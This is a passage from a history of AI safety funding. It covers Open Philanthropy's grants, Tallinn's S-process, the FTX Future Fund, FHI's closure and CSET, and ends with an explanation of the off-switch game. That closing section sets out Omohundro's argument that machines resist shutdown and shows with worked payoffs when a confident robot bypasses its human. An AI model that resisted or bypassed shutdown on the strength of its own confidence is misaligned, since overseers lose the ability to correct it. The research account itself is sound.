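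OpenAI did become that important, but it is much harder to establish what one director changed, a point that a participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* makes about boards in general. People also disagree about what the seat cost. According to the same discussion, OpenAI gave up little by offering it, because young organisations commonly offer seats to major backers, and Altman had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy accepted.

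Critics such as Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the approval of a leading safety donor was worth more to OpenAI than the money. Hoffman also wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. This is plausible, since its other AI safety grants in 2015 and 2016 came to about $8 million.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers discount Open Philanthropy's reasoning as they saw fit, but it did not make the advice independent. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best organisations to get close to largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI.

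### Did the money follow prestige?

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and now works on agent foundations, published a long criticism of these decisions in 2026. He thinks Karnofsky misjudged AI risk for eight years because MIRI lacked prestige, then made much the same mistake by giving most of the money to respected institutions and little to the people who had originally made the case for AI risk. Ngo argues that MIRI had been right so early that a funder willing to take long shots should have given it more than it could use.

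His main evidence is the size of the grants. For 2017 he lists $3.75 million for MIRI, almost $10 million for groups with ties to universities and $30 million for OpenAI. MIRI's share of the total is just under 9 percent, mostly because the OpenAI grant was so large. Without that grant, MIRI's share is about 27 percent.

Ngo also correctly observes that Russell received about ten times as much as MIRI in 2016, but Russell's Berkeley funding had to last five years.

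| Grant | Amount | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | 1 | $500,000 |
| Berkeley, August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 | $1.11 million |
| OpenAI, March 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 | $10 million |
| MIRI, October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 | $1.25 million |
| MIRI, February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 | $1.33 million |
| Berkeley, January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 | $2.39 million |

Per year, Berkeley's first grant was a little over twice MIRI's. From October 2017 MIRI was getting slightly more than Berkeley, and from February 2019, when two of its grants overlapped, more than twice as much. A funder that simply paid for prestige would hardly have done this. (Berkeley did have the security of a five-year commitment, which makes it easier to hire people.)

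Open Philanthropy said that one reason for its 2016 grant to MIRI was to pay for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review, but that this would not have justified the full amount. Ngo is therefore also too quick to call the grant largely a "participation grant".

The published reasons support Ngo better. Open Philanthropy valued Russell's reputation in his field and hoped that a major university would lend AI safety some of its standing. It increased MIRI's funding in 2017 partly because other machine-learning researchers admired the favourable reviewer. Ngo quotes Dewey's 2017 argument that agent foundations had won little support among AI researchers and so would do little to attract new people. Ngo saw this as deferring to people who did not yet take the danger seriously.

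Dewey's argument makes more sense if recruitment was the aim. A funder that wants to draw machine-learning researchers into a new subject has to care what they respect, even when they are wrong. Their respect is a poor guide to which research is sound, but Open Philanthropy had tried to judge that separately, and its advisers on MIRI included people who already worked on AI safety. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI.

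Prestige doesn't explain the OpenAI grant very well either, because OpenAI was little more than a year old and Open Philanthropy wanted a say in what it did. Ngo's complaint about this grant is that the money and the association helped OpenAI. He points out that $30 million would have been only 3 percent of the $1 billion that donors pledged when OpenAI launched, but that by TechCrunch's count they gave only $133 million. Open Philanthropy's share of that was almost 23 percent, so Ngo's figure of over 20 percent is right if TechCrunch's total is. OpenAI's spending in 2017 also suggests that the money mattered. Its cloud computing cost $7.9 million, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million would have covered nearly a third of the year's expenses. OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere, as it later raised far larger sums from investors, but Ngo doesn't think that excuses anyone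 who helped.

Wei Dai, whose warning about proofs Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, replied that Ngo was too kind to MIRI. Dai wrote that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, for about as long as Karnofsky had underrated AI risk. He argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for that attempt. Ngo asked how he knew MIRI still had that plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's plans from around 2013, which he didn't remember MIRI clearly retracting, and a later conversation with Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, who had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that MIRI was by then turning to a more limited AI designed for a particular task.

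This is thin evidence about 2016, but Dai was not the only person with this worry. Karnofsky recalled that in the early years MIRI's staff had thought they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Ngo's better reply was that MIRI's plan would have done little harm if it failed, because MIRI would not build a machine until the theory worked. OpenAI, by contrast, was building systems that nobody fully understood, and money spent on that could bring dangerous AI closer even if its safety work failed.

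Ngo's case also depends on how good MIRI's research was. Another commenter is evidently Vladimir Slepnev, since he says the paper on programs that cooperate by proof credits him with its main result. He thinks agent foundations has little to do with aligning the AI that companies are now building. He enjoys it as mathematics and leaves it to others to say whether it deserves funding. Ngo accepts that deep learning has come much closer to AGI than MIRI expected, without any new theory of intelligence. He still thinks it was a mistake to build alignment research around deep learning systems, an approach called prosaic alignment, instead of looking for a deeper theory.

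The advisers had doubted that agent foundations would be much use if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, and that judgement has held up fairly well so far. It probably limited MIRI's first grant more than the institute's lack of status did. But status and scientific judgement are hard to separate here, because Open Philanthropy chose its outside reviewers from academic computer science, and MIRI had warned that such people would need far more time to see the point of its work.

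### Totals, refusals and a new name

By one count, Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, then peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. The totals fluctuate because a multi-year grant counts in full in the year it is awarded. Most of the 2017 total was for OpenAI. These figures exclude policy grants, which included $55 million over five years, from 2019, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

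The funder also became more selective about its grantees. After Good Ventures withdrew from some areas of giving, Habryka complained that almost none of the people and groups who had shaped the early field, among them MIRI, CFAR and his own Lightcone, could still get money from Open Philanthropy for the work they thought most important. The official explanation was that the funder was leaving certain causes, but Habryka thought this misleading. As he understood it, a group could be disqualified for associating with the wrong people or ideas, however good its other work was. He blamed a fear of bad publicity and of embarrassing Moskovitz, which he believed ruled out policy groups even slightly right of centre.

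Habryka had lost funding himself and admitted that some of this was based on what he had heard. He also thought that Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman were exceptions who could still get grants. Another critic, who had more patience with political caution, agreed with him about policy and said that Open Philanthropy had tried to restrain people who wanted to warn politicians plainly about AGI. Open Philanthropy would probably have answered that these people were too inexperienced and might do harm. One reader suggested a more mundane explanation. The funder's website listed only two staff for technical AI safety grants, and the reader suspected that it wasn't making many.

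Even Habryka put Open Philanthropy's technical grants at about $50 million a year, and he considered it by far the largest funder in a field that spent around $400 million. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to give about $40 million over the next five months, which was more than the OpenAI grant but divided among many recipients.

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and organised its work into 13 subject-based funds open to other donors. Moskovitz had reportedly wanted for some time to bring in other wealthy people so that fewer decisions would depend on his money.

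## Other donors: Tallinn, Musk, FTX, governments and AI company staff

Before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in 2015, a few wealthy people and a larger number of small donors paid for most alignment work. Timelines names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the field up to 2012. Few other large donors would consider such an odd cause. Small donors supplied a substantial part of the Singularity Institute's budget, and Thiel's matching offer paid out only when they gave.

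Thiel appears to have last donated in 2015. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, kept donating and now gives far more than he did then.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 grant competition

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, just after the institute's conference in Puerto Rico. In the institute's press release, he said that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed. The institute set aside $6 million of the gift for a grant competition open to researchers anywhere. According to GiveWell, the competition's grants were the first explicitly meant to pay for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

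Almost 300 teams applied and 37 won. Max Tegmark announced the results in *And the winners are…* (2015), with awards totalling about $7 million over three years, including Open Philanthropy's contribution. The largest award went to a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy and was worth $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). The other 36 averaged roughly $150,000 each.

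Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led a project on how machines could learn what people value. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. Other grants went to projects further from the field's original concerns. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, Michael Webb of Stanford studied the economic effects of AI, and Heather Roff worked on keeping weapons under human control.

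Musk required the institute to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants asked for the same amount each year, so every one-year project funded from his money would have left money in the later years that the institute could not use. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 came without this condition and could pay for shorter projects. Open Philanthropy also persuaded some applicants to spread their work over more years.

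GiveWell described other problems with the competition. Reviewers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some applicants wondered whether such small sums justified the paperwork. Several applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds, which GiveWell suspected was partly why the winners included so little on deep learning. The competition did get established academics to work on safety, but it had less success with researchers in deep learning, the technology that would matter most.

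In the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial*, Oxford's Nick Bostrom said his share of the money would help create the largest group in the world working on the subject.

### Cryptocurrency gifts and the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2017 cryptocurrency prices soared, and several people who had grown rich from them gave to MIRI. Their donations were useful because Open Philanthropy's grant that year was meant to cover only about half of MIRI's budget.

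The Long-Term Future Fund started the same year. It is one of the Effective Altruism Funds, which pool donations and let a small committee decide where they go. It began making grants more regularly after a reorganisation in 2018, and by 2020 it was increasingly supporting individuals. Someone who wanted six months to retrain as an alignment researcher could apply to the fund, but had little chance with a foundation that funded institutes.

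Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and approved 263, for a total of about $9.1 million and an average grant of $34,600. It had many donors but was not very independent of Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, which had historically provided about 40 percent of its money. By 2023 the fund's managers were trying to reduce that share.

### Tallinn's fund and the S-process

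From 2017 Tallinn made grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to human survival. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took over this grantmaking in 2019. A copy of the fund's home page on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists totals of $2 million for 2019, $5 million for 2020 and $20 million for 2021. Timelines attributes the 2021 jump in Tallinn's giving mostly to the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, combined with a pledge he had made in 2020. The fund's total fell to $16 million in 2022, then rose to $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024 before falling to $35 million in 2025.

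Tallinn does not choose most of the recipients himself. He, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka designed a procedure called the "S-process", for "simulation", which the fund describes in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. A group of "recommenders" reads the applications, and a program combines their judgements with the donor's opinion of each recommender. It works roughly as follows:

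1. For each organisation, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do at every level of funding. In practice this means entering the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would do no good, and how sharply the curve bends in between. The curve can never rise.
2. The donor draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct one more dollar.
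3. The program gives $1,000 to the recommender whom the donor values most at that point. It then passes the money to the organisation where that recommender thinks it would do most good, taking into account everything the organisation has already received.
4. The program moves along the curves to the new, lower values and repeats the third step until the money runs out.

Suppose a donor has $100,000 and two recommenders, Ann and Ben. A research group and a training programme have applied. Ann scores the first dollar to the research group at 10 and the first dollar to the training programme at 7. Ben scores them at 0 and 9. The donor gives a score of 12 to the first dollar that Ann directs and 10 to the first that Ben directs. For simplicity, every score falls by one point for each $10,000, except Ben's zero, which doesn't change.

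| Spent so far | Donor's scores (Ann, Ben) | Ann's scores (research, training) | Ben's scores (research, training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 12, 10 | 10, 7 | 0, 9 |
| $20,000 | 10, 10 | 8, 7 | 0, 9 |
| $40,000 | 9, 9 | 7, 6 | 0, 8 |
| $100,000 | 6, 6 | 4, 3 | 0, 5 |

Ann directs the first $20,000, all of it to the research group, because the donor's score for her has to fall from 12 to 10 before Ben gets a turn. After that the donor values them equally, and the program alternates between them, $1,000 at a time. Ben gives only to the training programme. When the research group reaches $30,000, Ann's score for it has fallen to 7, the score she first gave the training programme. But Ben has put $10,000 into the training programme by then, which lowers her score for it to 6, so she keeps giving to the research group. The research group ends up with $60,000 and the training programme with $40,000.

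Without Ben, Ann would have given $15,000 of her $60,000 to the training programme. She didn't need to, because Ben was already paying for it. Ben thinks the research group is worthless, but he can't stop it from getting most of the money unless he changes Ann's mind or the donor's.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that its process deliberately favours organisations that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. This suits a field whose experts disagree about which research is useful, though it also lets one person's mistake through more easily than a committee would.

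The numbers can change after the first run, because recommenders meet several times to argue about the cases where they differ most and adjust their curves. Recommenders with a conflict of interest may have to recuse themselves. The donor has the final say and can also give money without waiting for the result. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Tegmark's research group at MIT before the round had finished, and the round ended with a recommendation of $223,000 for the group.

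The method also favours applicants who ask for a lot. An organisation with excellent uses for exactly $200,000 will probably get less than that, because its curve reaches zero at $200,000 and the last few thousand dollars score almost nothing. If it can describe even a passable use for another $200,000, its curve extends further and the first $200,000 scores much higher. A recommender can only partly correct for this by bending the curve.

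The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a funding round with six recommenders on a main track, three on a "freedom" track and three on a "fairness" track. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, received the largest recommendation, $2,035,000. MIRI's was $1,607,000, all but $46,000 of it from the freedom track. MIRI's Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon were main-track recommenders and would normally have had to recuse themselves from decisions about MIRI, which may partly explain the difference between tracks.

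The freedom track's three recommenders directed almost $14 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. That year the fund also introduced an artificial thirteenth recommender, whose curves were the average of the other twelve's. It directed $3.58 million, so broadly popular organisations also got some help.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund can reuse the curves after distributing its money to calculate how it would have distributed more. It reran the simulation for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With an extra $5 million, the evaluation group METR would have received another $220,000, and with an extra $15 million, $1.21 million. For 2026 the fund added three themed rounds to widen the range of organisations and causes it supports.

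### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 it briefly looked as if another cryptocurrency fortune would change the field's finances. In February the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who founded the exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion.

The EA Forum's article *Future Fund* lists a team of five, led by Nick Beckstead, who had helped decide Open Philanthropy's contribution to the 2015 competition. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism.

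By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million. The $160 million covers every cause the fund supported, though people often quote it in discussions of AI safety. Of the $132 million, only $20 million, or 15 percent, was for AI. The fund had committed $30 million to biological risks and other catastrophes, and $34 million to effective altruism itself. One company, HelixNano, received $10 million for work on a universal COVID vaccine.

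By the time FTX failed, the fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety. Some of its money for effective altruism may also have brought people into AI safety, so the line between the two categories is inexact. Its $20 million for AI in about four months was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund organised for all causes in 2022.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned that it would probably be unable to honour its commitments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Nobody has published a full account of how much the fund paid out. According to the EA Forum, the fund made around $100 million in grants. That would leave some $60 million of the $160 million unpaid, but this is a rough estimate and the two figures may not cover exactly the same grants.

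University researchers were among those who lost money. At least 20 at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and university projects had been due more than $13 million in total. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* summarises a news report that some academics had to abandon their PhDs. Paying grants in instalments made the problem worse, because a researcher might have taken on a three-year project after receiving money for only the first year. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people and organisations that the collapse had left short of money. It records $753,162 for individuals who had to change their career plans, and lists its help for organisations separately.

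Grantees could lose money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover the company's donations to repay creditors. A charity could therefore owe money it had already spent on salaries. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* reports that the FTX estate reached a settlement in November 2023 to recover $22.5 million in donations. The estate also looked into payments to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*.

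One widely repeated count, that FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations connected with AI, includes $500 million that it invested in Anthropic in return for shares. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the shares for more than FTX had paid, which benefited creditors, whereas the grants had already been spent.

### Government money since 2023

Governments began spending seriously on AI safety after the release of ChatGPT. Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, with an initial £100 million, and turned it into the UK AI Safety Institute later that year. The United States created its own institute. Governments use much of this money to employ staff who test advanced models, rather than to make grants as a foundation would. This spending gave people in the field a new kind of employer and gave governments some expertise of their own, but it did little directly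 for independent researchers looking for grants.

Other public money goes to outside researchers. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term projects, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers try to produce mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave, a goal familiar to MIRI's early supporters. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn, partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

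Eight years earlier, Musk had provided $6 million for what was then the main competition open to academics. ARIA's single programme is about ten times that size. But governments define safety in their own ways, and their budgets include security and reliability work that many alignment researchers would not consider part of their field.

### AI companies and their staff

The companies have given fairly little through joint funds. In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the total at over $10 million, less than a third of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund organised in 2023 alone. The companies also employ their own safety researchers, but donation figures don't include the cost of those teams.

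Their founders and employees may eventually give much more. In a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations.

If even a tenth of this money goes to AI safety, it could exceed everything Tallinn's fund has organised since 2019. But pledged shares are worth only what they sell for, and FTX's collapse showed that a donor's wealth can vanish before all its grants are paid. The donors may also prefer other causes, such as global health, which has always attracted a large share of effective altruists' money.

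### Why published totals disagree

It can be hard to say how much even one donor gave to AI safety in a single year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives three totals for its second round of 2023. The S-process recommended $9.16 million. Adding $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme for which Tallinn was also the largest donor, brings the total to $18.78 million. Including advance payments beyond what the process recommended brings it to $21.29 million. All three figures are correct, but comparing the first with another funder's equivalent of the third would be misleading.

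Timing also causes problems. A list of individual grants usually records all of a three-year award in the year the funder approves it, while the recipient's accounts may spread it over three years. Payments may also be conditional. In 2025, about $9.7 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million was in matching pledges, which recipients would get only if they raised money elsewhere.

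A fund's total also includes money for other causes. By one reader's count, about $29 million of the 2025 recommendations went to organisations working on AI, and most of the rest went to work on biological risks and various smaller causes. The estimate for AI ranged from $28.2 million to $30.6 million, depending on how the reader classified groups that work on several subjects.

Adding up different funders' totals also counts some money twice, because funders give to one another. In the same 2023 round, the Long-Term Future Fund was due to receive about $762,000 from Tallinn through the two programmes. The fund passed such money on to researchers, so the same dollars can appear both as a grant to the fund and as grants from it. The 40 percent of the fund's income that came from Open Philanthropy can be counted twice in the same way, as can Open Philanthropy's share of the National Science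 Foundation programme.

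## Research institutes at Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and elsewhere

In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted £13.3 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It was then the largest donation in the history of the university's philosophy faculty, but much of it went unspent. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the faculty had too little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze the institute's appointments.

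Most researchers found the subject odd, but a post at a famous university made the work look respectable to other academics and to officials. At least eight people from FHI were invited to speak to the British Parliament, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015. Universities also have doctoral students, who can spend years on one problem and later supervise students of their own.

A university often takes part of a grant for overheads such as buildings and administration, and it pays staff on its own scale. A department has to approve new posts, and its appointment panels look for publications in respected journals. These conditions suit a subject with established journals and a standard career path, and AI alignment had neither in 2005.

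### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI that year with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in all. The first grant covered three years. Up to 2016, about 60 percent of FHI's funding came from the school Martin had endowed. Private donors and the reinsurance company Amlin each supplied another 20 percent. FHI did research for Amlin on the danger of many insurers relying on the same flawed catastrophe models.

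While money was short, FHI had to do work that other academics recognised. It had a director and three paid researchers, and its first major project, for the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, though Sandberg admits that some of the research may have served mainly to fulfil grants. One member wrote on LessWrong that FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" because it had too little unrestricted money, and worried that private donors would then hold its lack of focus against it.

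AI became a main subject at FHI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety. Dewey later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI.

The work that followed was varied. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about when they expected machines to match people. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that many tasks don't need an agent with its own goals, a view close to what Karnofsky had said about "tools" in 2012. Jan Leike spent time at FHI before he helped develop RLHF. Owain Evans worked with two junior researchers on a widely used test of whether language models answer truthfully. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started an AI governance programme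 that grew into FHI's largest team.

FHI was founded four years before LessWrong and helped to create it, since Overcoming Bias, the blog LessWrong grew out of, began partly as an FHI project. Sandberg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had all belonged to the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, and ideas and people moved easily between Oxford and the forum afterwards.

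### The freeze and the closure

FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money, with occasional exceptions. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), reports that every former staff member he spoke to thought the freezes were an attempt to throttle their work. Staff jokingly measured paperwork in "Oxfords", with one Oxford equal to the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project forecasting the spread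 of COVID-19, found a donor willing to pay for a worldwide version, but the project never expanded because the university's rules made the money too hard to accept, especially as some of it would have gone to outside software engineers.

Oxford has said much less. In a statement to the philosophy news site Daily Nous, published in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, the university called the decision difficult and praised FHI's contribution, but gave no reason. Bostrom says officials told him the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute. The faculty's chair declined an interview with Ough, so most of the evidence for the faculty's side comes from people who had worked at FHI.

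Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would sound. The LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* compares the institute to a fish that had outgrown its hole and could only enlarge it by upsetting the neighbours.

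FHI's hiring practices also made conflict likely. It wanted computer scientists and generalists, but the faculty made senior appointments from outside philosophy almost impossible. FHI preferred contracts of two or three years because the university could hardly ever dismiss anyone, and it offered extensions to perhaps 30 percent of its hires. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

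In January 2023 a critic found an email from 1996 in which Bostrom had called black people less intelligent than white people and quoted a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology, and the university suspended him while it investigated. That August the university told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, it also said the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure. The freeze began more than two years before the email surfaced, so the email can't have caused it, but the suspension left FHI without a director when it badly needed one.

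Hostility within the faculty may have mattered too, but another young, ambitious institute in the same faculty, the Global Priorities Institute, was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024. Its research looked more like ordinary academic philosophy. FHI's leaders had considered moving to the physics department or leaving Oxford, but they stayed because they valued the university's name. Dafoe's programme left in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

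### Two centres at Cambridge

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Tallinn was the only one of the three who had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from FHI to become the centre's first executive director, and Sandberg credits him with turning the plan into a real institute. LessWrong's influence on the centre therefore came mostly through Tallinn and FHI. The centre studies biological and environmental dangers as well as AI.

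The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. Cambridge runs it with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Its researchers study both the present and long-term effects of AI. LessWrong had little influence on the centre beyond the centre's links with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2023 Cambridge made the centre and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk part of a larger Institute for Technology and Humanity.

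Some of the best-known work from Cambridge was done jointly with Oxford. Shahar Avin of the existential risk centre helped lead the writing of a 2018 report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. The report grew out of an FHI workshop. Avin also led the design of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players explore how competition over advanced AI might unfold.

### Georgetown's policy centre

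In Washington, a university's main attraction was access to government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* announced it as the country's largest centre on AI and policy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Other founding staff had worked at the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

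Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the grant. The funder thought national security officials often confused being ahead in technology with being safe, although a lead does not prevent accidents and pursuing one can start an arms race. It wanted officials to have good advice before they made major decisions about AI, but worried that the centre might draw their attention to AI too soon and bring on harmful regulation.

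LessWrong people were more involved in funding CSET than in running it. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner, the centre's first director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and had been affiliated with Dafoe's group at Oxford. Most of the other founding staff came from government, business or other universities.

Open Philanthropy had warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went to the White House in 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million over three years. Together with $8 million granted that January, this brought its total grants to CSET to about $102 million. According to the EA Forum's article *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the centre had more than 50 full-time staff by July 2022 and over $100 million available for the next five years.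 That figure looks more like the total granted than the amount remaining, because CSET had already been spending for three years.

CSET was still part of Georgetown in September 2026, when it advertised for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* to study how the United States, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively. This work is not closely related to alignment. CSET contributes to AI safety mostly in policy and in training people who may later work in government.

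### Berkeley and the off-switch game

Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at Berkeley in 2016 with money from Open Philanthropy, was much closer to alignment research. Russell had come to the subject largely on his own, but his centre hired some people from the community, including Andrew Critch of CFAR and MIRI. One of its best-known results began with the question of how to build a machine that lets people switch it off, which MIRI had already worked on.

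Russell summed up Omohundro's argument that most machines would resist being switched off by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Researchers from MIRI and FHI had tried to prevent this in 2015 by adding terms to the robot's goal. At best, they could make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried leaving the robot unsure what its goal was. Their game has two players, a human and a robot, and both receive the same payoff: the value to the human of whatever happens. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It moves first and can do one of three things:

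- act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of *U*;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it, for a payoff of *U*, or switch the robot off, for a payoff of 0;
- switch itself off, also for a payoff of 0.

Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and let E stand for the average over the robot's probabilities. The robot's incentive to wait is then

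Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. A perfectly rational human allows every helpful action and stops every harmful one, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Δ is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both kinds of outcome.

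Suppose a household robot plans to throw away a pile of old papers. It estimates a 70 percent chance that this is worth +10 to the owner and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, leaving the owner free to switch it off, and the owner never makes a mistake, the average rises to 7 because the loss is avoided. The robot therefore gains 3 by leaving its off switch alone.

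The calculation changes if the owner sometimes presses the wrong button. The table shows the average payoffs for robots with different levels of confidence, assuming the owner is equally likely to make a mistake whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, owner never wrong | Wait, owner wrong 10% of the time | Wait, owner wrong 40% of the time |
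|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

With these payoffs, a robot does better to wait for its owner only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. The robot that is 70 percent confident will therefore wait for an owner who is wrong 10 percent of the time, but the robot that is 95 percent confident will not. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect owner, and it will bypass any owner who might be wrong.

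Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a slightly more realistic human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and found the same trade-off. They did not think a machine should always defer. For example, they thought a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

In the group's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely uncertain.

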